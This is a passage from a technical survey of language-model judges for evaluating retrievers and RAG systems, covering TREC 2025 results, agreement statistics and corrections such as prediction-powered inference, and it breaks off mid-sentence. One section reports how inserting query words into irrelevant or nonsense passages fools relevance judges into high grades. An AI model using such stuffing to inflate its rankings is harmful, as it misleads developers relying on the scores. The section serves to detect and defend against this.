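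For TREC 2025, the organisers combined several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade passages for longer requests. Upadhyay and colleagues report a high correlation between automatic and manual rankings of retrieval runs. Agreement was weaker on individual requests, so the judge is more useful for choosing a retriever for general use than for comparing retrievers on a particular request.

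The track also invited teams to submit their own relevance labels, which matched the assessors' labels far less well. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Judge model | Same grade as the assessor | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, the best submission | 34% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1, the better of two with the parts of the request listed | 21% | 0.19 |

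The best submissions agreed with assessors on 30–34% of passages. One of them reached 32% with a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance. The scale has five grades, and when an assessor gives a 4, an exact-match count treats a judge's 3 as just as wrong as a 0. This makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are, but the low agreement is still a reason for caution when filtering passages by grade.

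Despite the poor agreement on labels, human and automatic grades gave similar retrieval scores. The best retriever had an nDCG of 0.69 with human grades and 0.68 with automatic ones, and for most others the two scores differed by less than 0.05. This is probably because nDCG divides a retriever's total by the best total possible with the same grades, so a judge that grades every passage higher raises both totals.

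Strict vital recall, the share of essential facts that an answer fully contains, has no such protection. The organisers calculated it in four ways, each using language models more than the last. The table shows the results for one system, LAS-agentic-RAG-agent, and the average for the 20 systems that people assessed fully.

| Who lists the facts | Who checks the answers for them | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | Average of 20 systems |
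|---|---|---|---|
| Models draft, people edit | People | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Models draft, people edit | GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Models, using passages graded by people | GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Models, using passages graded by models | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The first two rows use the same answers and the same list of facts, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.50 comes entirely from GPT-4.1 giving credit where people didn't. The ranking changed much less. The published scores for the 20 systems give a tau of about 0.84 between the two settings, although the top two systems swapped places. If the pass mark were 0.40, no system would pass with human checking, but seven would with GPT-4.1.

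The fully automatic score of 0.41 is the closest to the human score, but probably by coincidence. The organisers saw the most scatter in that setting. The fully automatic lists were apparently harder to satisfy, which partly offset GPT-4.1's lenient scoring. A developer can't rely on these two errors to keep offsetting each other when the systems or questions change.

Support scores showed a similar pattern. The open model gpt-oss-120b produced a ranking of runs that correlated highly with the assessors', but it inflated some runs' scores more than others'. It gave cluster-generation and lg_nt_q4d12l3_c almost the same weighted recall (0.792 and 0.793), whereas the assessors gave them 0.75 and 0.48, so its scores would have badly misled anyone choosing between the two. The run lg_nt_q4d12l3_c came 17th by the human scores and 6th by the automatic ones.

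### The Auto-Judge benchmark

Most of these studies test one judge on one track. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same judges on the RAG, RAGTIME and DRAGUN tracks of TREC 2025. In DRAGUN, systems write short reports to help readers decide whether to trust a news article.

The prompted judges used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both open models from 2024. On RAG and RAGTIME, they followed UMBRELA's prompt but graded whole answers instead of passages. On DRAGUN, they followed a prompt about how well the report helps the reader assess the article, its sources and any bias. The researchers compared them with a baseline that uses no language model and scores a text by the words it shares with the request and by its length, with a penalty below 50 words or above 500. The table gives tau against each track's official scores.

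| Judge | RAG | DRAGUN | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching baseline | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

On the RAG track, a tau of about 0.5 means that the judge and the official scores rank roughly a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders. This is far below UMBRELA's 0.89 a year earlier, but the task was different. In 2024, UMBRELA used GPT-4o to grade individual passages, and the organisers combined those grades into scores for retrievers. Here a weaker model gives each answer a single grade from 0 to 3, while the official score depends on how many essential facts the answer contains. The prompt doesn't list those facts, so the judge can easily give the same grade to a thorough answer and a thin one.

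On DRAGUN, the word-matching baseline beat both prompted judges. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the different task. But the prompted judges did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.34 and 0.36, against 0.27), and they tracked the size of the gaps between systems slightly better. The track had only 28 runs from nine teams, so the baseline's lead of 0.10 over Qwen2.5 could be chance. Still, a developer should compare a prompted judge with a baseline this simple before paying for the judge.

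A judge's instructions may matter more than its model. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes how three assessors researched each DRAGUN article and wrote questions that a good report should answer. One assessor merged the lists, and each question was worth 4, 2 or 1 points depending on its importance. An automated judge that scores reports against the merged lists reached a tau of 0.87 with the human ranking. This judge also had a different design and model, so the lists may not explain the whole difference in agreement, but they do give it the assessors' own criteria.

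Judges built on the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better than those built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but the benchmark doesn't yet show by how much. Submissions to the follow-up track for 2026 closed on 14 October, according to its website (TREC Auto-Judge, 2025). The comparison with human assessments will come after the TREC 2026 conference.

### When a model produced the official scores

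A high tau on RAGTIME partly reflects agreement between two language models, because Llama 3.3 70B produced much of the benchmark's ground truth. People wrote the nuggets, but Llama judged whether each report contained them and whether the citations supported its sentences.

The results hint that a judge agrees better with official scores when they come from a model in its own family. Llama 3.1 beat Qwen2.5 on RAGTIME but lost to it on the other two tracks, and Farzi and colleagues call this unsurprising given the source of the official scores. The differences are small, though, and the best judge on RAGTIME's main score combined Qwen2.5's relevance grades with Llama 3.1's citation checks.

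Even closely related judges didn't agree well. Farzi and colleagues ran the citation-checking prompt from RAGTIME's own scoring software on Llama 3.1 instead of 3.3, and combined the verdicts slightly differently. The tau with the official support scores was only 0.47. If such small changes can reorder so many systems, published scores should be reported with the exact model and scoring formula.

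RAGTIME's organisers did compare the automatic scores with human ones, on reports of up to 2,000 characters. Lawrie and colleagues report these figures for the multilingual run that people ranked first:

| | By people | By Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nuggets covered | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Share of sentences supported | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| F1 of the two | 0.15 | 0.56 |

(The organisers averaged F1 over the requests, so it can't be calculated directly from the two rows above it.) Over all runs, the tau between human and automatic F1 was 0.62. A version of tau that discounts swaps between systems with similar scores was even lower, at 0.50, so near-ties don't explain the disagreement.

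The human scores were also based partly on a model's judgements. Assessors were supposed to check 25,032 pairs of a sentence and a cited document, but an assignment error kept 7,961 of them from reaching an assessor, so GPT-5 Mini judged those instead. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81.

Lawrie and colleagues tested how much the missing labels mattered. When they counted every missing pair as unsupported, the ranking by F1 was almost identical to the ranking with GPT-5 Mini's labels filled in (tau = 0.999). When they counted every missing pair as supported, tau fell to 0.77. The first result shows only that GPT-5 Mini rejected most of the missing pairs, not that the missing labels are harmless. The ranking could have been quite different if assessors had judged more of those pairs as supported.

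### Agreement between judges

Some researchers check a judge against other automated judges instead of people. High agreement can show that the instructions are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, but the models may still make the same mistakes.

In the TREC 2024 support study, Thakur and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 405B the 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, with the same prompt. On the pairs from the first condition, Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, while the independent person's was 0.29. Both models marked about half of the sample as partial support, whereas the person marked half as full support. A researcher who had checked GPT-4o's labels only against Llama's would have been much too confident in them.

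*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on answers to open-ended questions from Reddit. Five small models wrote the answers without retrieval. Three judges (Phi-4, Gemma-3 and Yi-1.5) scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how well it reflected the replies Reddit users had posted. The researchers call the second score faithfulness, although the five models never saw those replies. Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness, both above the usual threshold of 0.80 for reliable measurement.

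Half of the 10,000 items, however, paired a question with an answer to a different question. All three judges gave these mismatched answers an average relevance score of about 1.2, and the real ones between 4.1 and 4.6. It is easy to see that an answer about breakfast doesn't fit a question about video games, and agreement on such cases raises the overall figure.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two judges score 100 real answers by tossing a coin between 4 and 5. They agree on half of them, exactly as often as chance would predict, so their kappa is 0. Now add 100 mismatched answers that both judges always score 1. A common version of kappa for graded scores weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

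weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The judges differ by one point on 50 of the 200 items, so the observed average squared difference is 0.25. Shuffling each judge's scores over all 200 items would often pair a 1 with a 4 or a 5, raising the average to 6.375. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/6.375 = 0.96, which suggests almost perfect agreement even though the judges' scores for real answers contain no information.

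Krishnappa and colleagues pooled the two groups because alpha can be low when nearly all scores fall in a narrow range, even if the judges usually give the same score. They could have addressed this by also reporting raw agreement for the real answers, or by including answers that range from poor to excellent. Agreement on the pooled items mainly shows that the judges can tell a real answer from a mismatched one.

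The judges were much less useful for comparing the five models. Their faithfulness scores hardly separated the models. Their relevance scores did somewhat better, but ranked the models largely by answer length. The models may have been similar in quality, and the researchers can't rule that out without human ratings. They acknowledge that they haven't yet checked the judges against people.

Farinas and colleagues found similar agreement between newer judges. They compared GPT-5.4's ranking of seven chatbot models with rankings by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B. Spearman's rho, another measure of how similar two rankings are, was between 0.89 and 0.96, and all three judges ranked GPT-5.4 first. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 came first only because it was judging itself. But people scored answers from only one of the seven models, so the study can't show whether they would have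 ranked the models in the same order.

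## Correcting a judge with a small labelled sample

A judge that ranks systems well can still give each of them the wrong score, and sometimes the score itself matters. Before launching its assistant, the shop may want to know what share of the answers are unfaithful. Human labels on a few hundred answers can correct the judge's average, but those answers have to come from the system the shop is scoring.

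### Why more answers don't remove the bias

In the first section's table of 200 answers, the judge passed 148 of the 156 faithful answers, so its sensitivity, q₁, is 0.95. It rejected 24 of the 44 unfaithful ones, so its specificity, q₀, is 0.55. If θ is the true share of faithful answers, the previous section's formula for the judge's expected pass rate becomes:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The two kinds of error cancel only when θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is about 90% for this judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the judge's average is too high below that point and too low above it.

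Suppose the shop now runs the judge on 5,000 more answers from the same system, and the judge passes 86% of them. The usual 95% interval is 85% to 87%. With 500,000 answers, the interval would be a fifth of a percentage point wide, but it would still be centred on the judge's pass rate rather than the true rate. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the errors happened to cancel.

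### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. For one answer, let Y be the human label and f the judge's verdict, with 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. Y always equals f + (Y − f), so the same is true of the averages:

true rate = (judge's average) + (average human-minus-judge difference)

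The judge can supply the first term from as many answers as the shop likes. The second term requires human labels, but a random sample is enough to estimate it. With N unlabelled and n labelled answers, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first sum is over the unlabelled answers and the second over the labelled ones. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, because the second term measures and removes the judge's bias. The correction is towards what the annotators would have said, including any mistakes they make. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

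The two samples are separate, so their variances add up:

Var(θ̂) = σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y − f)/n

Here σ²(f) is the variance of the judge's verdicts and σ²(Y − f) is the variance of the differences. The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 × √Var(θ̂). For the shop:

1. The judge's average on the 5,000 unlabelled answers is 0.86.
2. On the 200 labelled answers, the human was more generous on 8 and stricter on 20, so the average difference is (8 − 20)/200 = −0.06.
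3. The estimate is 0.86 − 0.06 = 0.80.
4. The verdicts have a variance of 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120, which contributes 0.120/5,000 = 0.00002.
5. The differences have a variance of 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.136, which contributes 0.136/200 = 0.00068.
6. The margin is 1.96 × √0.00071 = 0.052.

The shop can therefore report 80%, plus or minus 5.2 points. The 200 human labels alone give 78%, plus or minus 5.7. The judge's 5,000 verdicts narrowed the margin by only half a point, which labelling about 43 more answers would also have done.

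The gain is small because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between the judge's labels and the human's. The judge disagrees with the human on 14% of the answers, so the variance of the differences (0.136) is almost as large as that of the human labels (0.172). If they had disagreed on 8 of the 200 answers, four in each direction, the margin would be 2.9 points, which would otherwise take about 770 human labels.

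A judge with a given error rate helps most when half the system's answers are faithful, because the labels vary most then. If 98% of answers are faithful, the labels have a variance of only 0.02, and a judge that is wrong about 3% of the answers makes the interval wider than it would be with the labels alone. *PPI++*, a refinement of the method, addresses this problem.

### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

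*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, to the judge's contribution:

θ̂ = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The program picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, so in large samples the result is never less precise than the human labels alone. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is:

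λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/σ²(f)

The covariance, Cov(Y, f), measures how much the labels and verdicts vary together. In the table it is 0.74 − 0.78 × 0.84 = 0.085, and σ²(f) is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, so λ is about 0.61. The estimate becomes 0.78 + 0.61 × 0.02 = 79.2%, plus or minus 4.8 percentage points.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

A second approach comes from medical screening, where researchers use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Solving the equation for the judge's expected pass rate gives:

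θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.86 + 0.545 − 1) / (0.545 + 0.949 − 1) = 0.405/0.494, or 82%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language model judges and give its variance:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here m₀ = 44 is the number of labelled answers that people found unfaithful, and m₁ = 156 is the number they found faithful. The margin is 8.1 points, which is wider than it would be if we ignored the judge.

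The two corrections differ because they treat a change in the judge's pass rate differently. The judge passed 84% of the labelled answers and 86% of the others. Prediction-powered inference treats this two-point difference as a two-point rise in the share of faithful answers. The second correction assumes that q₀ and q₁ stay fixed. The judge's pass rate then rises by only about half a point for each one-point rise in the share of faithful answers, so a two-point difference implies a rise of about four points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the second correction is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J.

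| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 78.0% | ±5.7 | 200 |
| *PPI++* | 0.61 | 79.2% | ±4.8 | 286 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 80.0% | ±5.2 | 243 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 2.02 | 82.0% | ±8.1 | About 100 |

If the shop chose the 200 answers at random from the same pool, the two-point gap is probably due to chance, since the judge's pass rate on 200 answers has a standard error of 2.6 points. In that case, the low weight in *PPI++* is the best choice. If the 200 answers are from an earlier month and the system has improved since, the sensitivity and specificity correction is better, provided the judge still makes each kind of error at the same rate.

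Lee and colleagues simulated that second case. They kept the judge's two error rates fixed and set the true rate to 50% in the unlabelled data, while varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the true rate differed between the two datasets, but their correction wasn't.

### How the methods compare

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods when the labelled answers are a random sample. It proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, *PPI++* with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further information.

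They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Each of three comparisons had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random tenth of them as the labelled sample. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| *PPI++* | 27–30 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
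| Sensitivity and specificity | 76–96 points |

An interval 96 points wide is almost useless to the developer. The *PPI++* result isn't impressive either, because the judges apparently added nothing to it. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. They were predicting which answer people would prefer, which is more a matter of taste than whether a policy page supports a claim.

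Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone. For that, a judge must correctly label at least 85% of the good answers and 85% of the bad ones when half the answers are good. Both figures rise to 89% when 80% of the answers are good. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. These thresholds apply only to their correction, since *PPI++* can get some benefit from a much weaker judge.

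### What ARES saved

ARES trains classifiers for each document collection and corrects their scores with prediction-powered inference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared it with labelling 150 answers from each of nine mock systems, 1,350 in all. ARES used one set of 300 labels for all nine systems, 78% fewer, and its average Kendall's tau with the true ranking was 0.08 higher.

The baseline had a hard task because the mock systems' success rates were only 2.5 points apart, and a rate estimated from 150 labels has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Neighbouring systems would often be ranked in the wrong order by chance. The test design also favoured ARES, because every mock system drew its right and wrong examples from the same sources, so the classifier's error rates should have been nearly the same for each one. Sharing labels across systems is safe when those rates match, but they may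 differ between real systems.

On real systems, the 95% intervals were on average 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, and they contained the true rate more than 95% of the time. ARES's two faithfulness estimates on the attribution data were within 2.5 points of the truth. But estimates from the 200 human labels alone would typically be off by only about 3.5 points in one case and 2.5 in the other, so these two results don't show that the classifier helped.

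Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend at least 150 labels. They varied the number on three of the datasets, and these are the average values of tau over context relevance and answer relevance:

| Human labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

By their standard for success, a tau above 0.9, the shop would need about 300 human labels. They also tried replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4, which lowered tau in five of six tests. This corrects the classifier towards GPT-4's labels, so any errors in them stay in the score.

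It is unclear why more labels improved the ranking. When all systems share one labelled set, prediction-powered inference adds the same amount to every score, which can't change their order. More labels may have helped because ARES also uses them to decide when to stop training its classifiers. That wouldn't explain why the correction itself raised tau in the main test, so ARES may have applied it differently to each system.

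### A correction from one system can mislead on another

In the previous section's example, the judge catches about half of the first system's errors, which contradict the context, but only a tenth of the second's, which are plausible additions. Suppose the shop labels answers from the first system and uses them to correct both scores.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faithful answers | 80% | 70% |
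| Judge's score | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels from the first system | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, labels from the first system | 80.0% | 97.0% |

Both corrections work for the first system and fail for the second. The sensitivity and specificity correction makes the second system's score less accurate, because dividing by J doubles the gap between the two systems. Applying the same correction of either kind to both systems cannot fix the ranking, because the system the judge scored higher will still be higher afterwards.

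Sharing labels between systems can produce wrong estimates even when the systems make the same kinds of errors. If only 40% of a third system's answers were faithful, the judge in the 200-answer table would pass about 65%. Subtracting the six points estimated from those 200 answers leaves 59%, still 19 points too high. The sensitivity and specificity correction would give the correct figure of 40%.

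Fiedler found a real case of the first problem. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged whether their answers were correct. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
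| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| *PPI++*, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with the true difference well outside the interval. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw difference by Qwen's J (−12.7/0.382), which more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. *PPI++* with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the interval again excluded the true difference. The method is unbiased when the labels are a random sample, so this may have been an unlucky sample.

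Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each system before sharing labels, and not sharing them if the values clearly differ. This check can miss a problem. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still reported a lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The check also requires labels from both systems, which reduces the saving from sharing them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes a similar test in its software, which applies a correction to a new system only if the test shows that the correction transfers.

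### How many labels to collect

The number of labels depends on the precision the shop needs and on how well the verdicts track the labels. If ρ is the correlation between the two, then n labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth about this many labels alone:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In this formula, N is the total number of answers, labelled or not. For the shop's judge, ρ² is 0.31, so 200 labels out of 5,200 answers give an estimate as precise as 286 labels would alone, as in the earlier table. For a margin of 3 points, the shop would need about 730 human labels alone, or about 530 with *PPI++* and the judge's 5,000 verdicts. At two minutes per answer, using the judge would save nearly seven hours of reading.

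Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this formula in simulations and suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a kappa of about 0.6 for yes-or-no verdicts. At a ρ² of 0.4, the judge increased the effective number of labels by about half. Below a ρ² of 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The shop's judge, with a kappa of 0.55, falls between these two thresholds.

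Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each system and sets a hard minimum of 15. The statistical methods start to become reliable at these sample sizes, but the estimate may still be too imprecise to be useful. With 30 labels, prediction-powered inference would give the shop a margin of error of about 13 points.

How the shop chooses which answers to label matters as much as how many it labels. If it labels only those that customers complained about, the average difference won't apply to the rest. A simple random sample avoids this problem. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a more efficient design that collects more human labels for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts those labels poorly. The shop could, for example, label a larger share of the answers that combine several passages. It would then have to weight each label to account for the answer's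 known chance of selection.

The shop also shouldn't tune the judge on the labels it will use for the correction. If someone rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with those 200 answers, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is on new ones, and the correction will be too small. ARES does use the same labels to decide when to stop training, but this probably causes much less overfitting than rewriting a prompt.

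The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a test should report a difference only 5% of the time. On rating scales, tests on raw verdicts reported false differences most often when agreement between judge and human was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A judge in close agreement with people can still slightly favour one system, and because its verdicts contain little random noise, that preference will look like a real difference in a large test. Yes-or-no verdicts were safer, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false differences about 37% of the time in one scenario.

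The same approach works for retrievers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to precision at K, the share of a retriever's top K passages that are relevant. The approach needed adapting because people label individual passages, but precision at K is calculated for a whole query.

Labelling 200 answers from each of the shop's 36 versions would take 240 hours, as long as reading every answer in its 200-question test. The shop could instead use the raw scores to drop the clearly weak versions, then label 200 answers from each of the three that score highest, which takes 20 hours. People should label answers to the same questions for all three, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. A version with unusual errors could still be wrongly included in the three, but people would find those errors when labelling its answers.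 The greater risk is dropping a good version because the judge scored it too low, so it makes sense to label about 30 answers from any rejected version built very differently from the rest.

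## Systematic errors of automated judges

Random errors make a difference between two systems harder to detect, but errors that favour one kind of passage or answer can reverse it. Suppose the shop tests two retrievers, X and Y, on 50 passages each, and people judge 30 of X's passages and 25 of Y's to be relevant. Judge 1 gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, whatever the passage contains, so on average it accepts 28 passages from X and 25 from Y. Judge 2 accepts every relevant passage, but it also accepts irrelevant ones that repeat the customer's words. Y returns 10 of these irrelevant passages because it works by matching words, while X returns 2, so Judge 2 accepts 32 passages from X and 35 from Y.

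| | Relevant passages from X | Relevant passages from Y | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 25 | |
| Judge 1, random errors | 28 | 25 | 20 of 100 |
| Judge 2, fooled by matching words | 32 | 35 | 12 of 100 |

Judge 2 makes fewer mistakes than judge 1, yet it ranks the worse retriever first. Testing more passages would help only judge 1.

A judge does less harm if it is about equally strict with everything. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave lower scores, but both judges gave higher scores when GPT-5.5 had been set to reason for longer.

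### Overrating

Relevance judges often grade passages too generously. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on TREC's Deep Learning passages from 2019 and 2020. They gave the models versions of the UMBRELA prompt and compared the models' 0–3 grades with those of the human assessors.

| Judge model | Graded too high | Graded too low | Average excess |
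|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62–67% | 5–8% | 0.74–0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 54–55% | 7–10% | 0.56–0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50–51% | 8–12% | 0.56–0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45–47% | 7–10% | 0.46–0.52 |

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a judge can't underrate a passage that people graded 0. Most errors were also small. The models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. Their confidence didn't help identify wrongly accepted passages, because it was about as high for those as for rightly accepted ones.

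The models also compared pairs of passages that people had graded differently, once in each order. In 24–45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order. When it didn't change, it was right 85–93% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders therefore shows which choices to distrust, but it requires twice as many model calls.

To find out what raises a grade, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive sentences made no consistent difference, but shorter versions got lower grades. Longer versions tended to raise low grades and sometimes lowered high ones. Part of that pattern may be chance, because the researchers picked passages by the judge's first grade, and a passage with the lowest grade can only move up.

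Overrating also affects judges of whole RAG systems. *The RAT* reports that its judges of retrieval and answers counted many failures as successes on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and so overstated success rates.

But some judges are too strict. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had three models judge whole Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini accepted only 10–22% of the irrelevant articles, but they rejected 28–43% of the relevant ones. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles but also 52–70% of the irrelevant ones. A developer can't know whether a judge is too strict or too generous without checking it against human labels.

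### Query words in irrelevant passages

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, noticed that passages that LLM judges wrongly accepted contained more of the query's words than passages they rightly rejected. To test whether these words caused the errors, they generated nonsense passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With a short prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". When the query was inserted into real but irrelevant passages, GPT-4 raised the grade more often, but usually only to 1. GPT-4o was much harder to fool, particularly with nonsense passages.

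Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of sentence, each placed at the start of an irrelevant passage. One of their queries was "do goldfish grow".

| Added sentence | Resulting grades |
|---|---|
| An answer that avoids the query's words and calls goldfish "orange cyprinids" | Mostly 1 or 2 |
| A statement that "goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | Gemma: much like a real answer. Qwen: mostly 0 |
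| The query itself | Gemma: mostly 3. Mistral and Qwen: much less affected |

TREC's scale gives a 2 to an answer hidden among other material, so a 2 is arguably correct in the first row and only the 1s are too low. The researchers, however, interpret the row as a failure to recognise relevance. Gemma's 3s in the last row are plain errors.

Saha and colleagues found that word overlap between query and article correlated only weakly with Llama's mistakes (rank correlation 0.26–0.28). However, they looked only at irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly. Most of these probably contained the query's words, which would make any effect hard to see.

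Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a relevance judge. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet gave a 2 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", which the human assessor had graded 0. Errors of two or more grades were uncommon, occurring on at most 7.7% of the 2022 passages. The researchers didn't insert query words on purpose, so their results don't show how often doing so would mislead Sonnet.

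### Remedies for overrating

Alaofi and colleagues propose adding doctored passages to a judge's test set. The shop could insert "How long do I have to return a laptop?" into its opening hours and check that the judge still gives the passage a 0. This test only detects the fault, but the usual agreement figures can miss it. With the short prompt, the judge's labels agreed well with people's labels, yet the judge was easiest to fool.

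Asking GPT-4 for an explanation lowered its acceptance rate from 53% of passages to 31%, close to the human rate of 33%. The share of its acceptances that were right rose from 56% to 68%, but the share of its rejections that were wrong also rose, from 8% to 18%. GPT-4o hardly changed when asked for an explanation.

Yu and colleagues suggest using judges for yes-or-no verdicts, because the judges overrated relevance less often on that scale than on the 0–3 scale. Collecting 0–3 grades and counting 2 and 3 as relevant may work better, since the judges in their study overrated relevance less this way than when asked directly for yes or no.

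Human labels for the same query help more. For each query, Agichtein and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs that grade passages mainly by matching words and phrases, then averaged the grades. When they also gave Opus 16 human-graded passages for the query, most of the bias towards high grades disappeared. On the 2021 passages, agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The same labels raised Sonnet's alpha from 0.64 to 0.71, but Sonnet still graded too high. They picked the 16 passages to cover every grade, which requires knowing the grades beforehand. Labelling just the three passages that best matched the query's words made almost no difference.

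A developer can also choose a judge whose pass rate matches that of people. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared three models with three attorneys on 341 checks of legal answers. The models' kappas were nearly the same (0.71 to 0.73), so the researchers chose GPT-5.4, whose pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. It wrongly passed 5.6% and wrongly failed 7.0%. Matching the pass rate brings the average score closer to the truth, but the errors could still favour one system over another.

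### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour answers from its own model or from the same family of models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes early evidence from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who compared the scores a model gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers, and studied how this gap related to the model's ability to recognise its own writing. The gap does not by itself show bias, because a model whose answers really are better should score them higher.

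Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two explanations by adding human scores. Leaving out a constant for each quality they rated, their formula for a given judge is:

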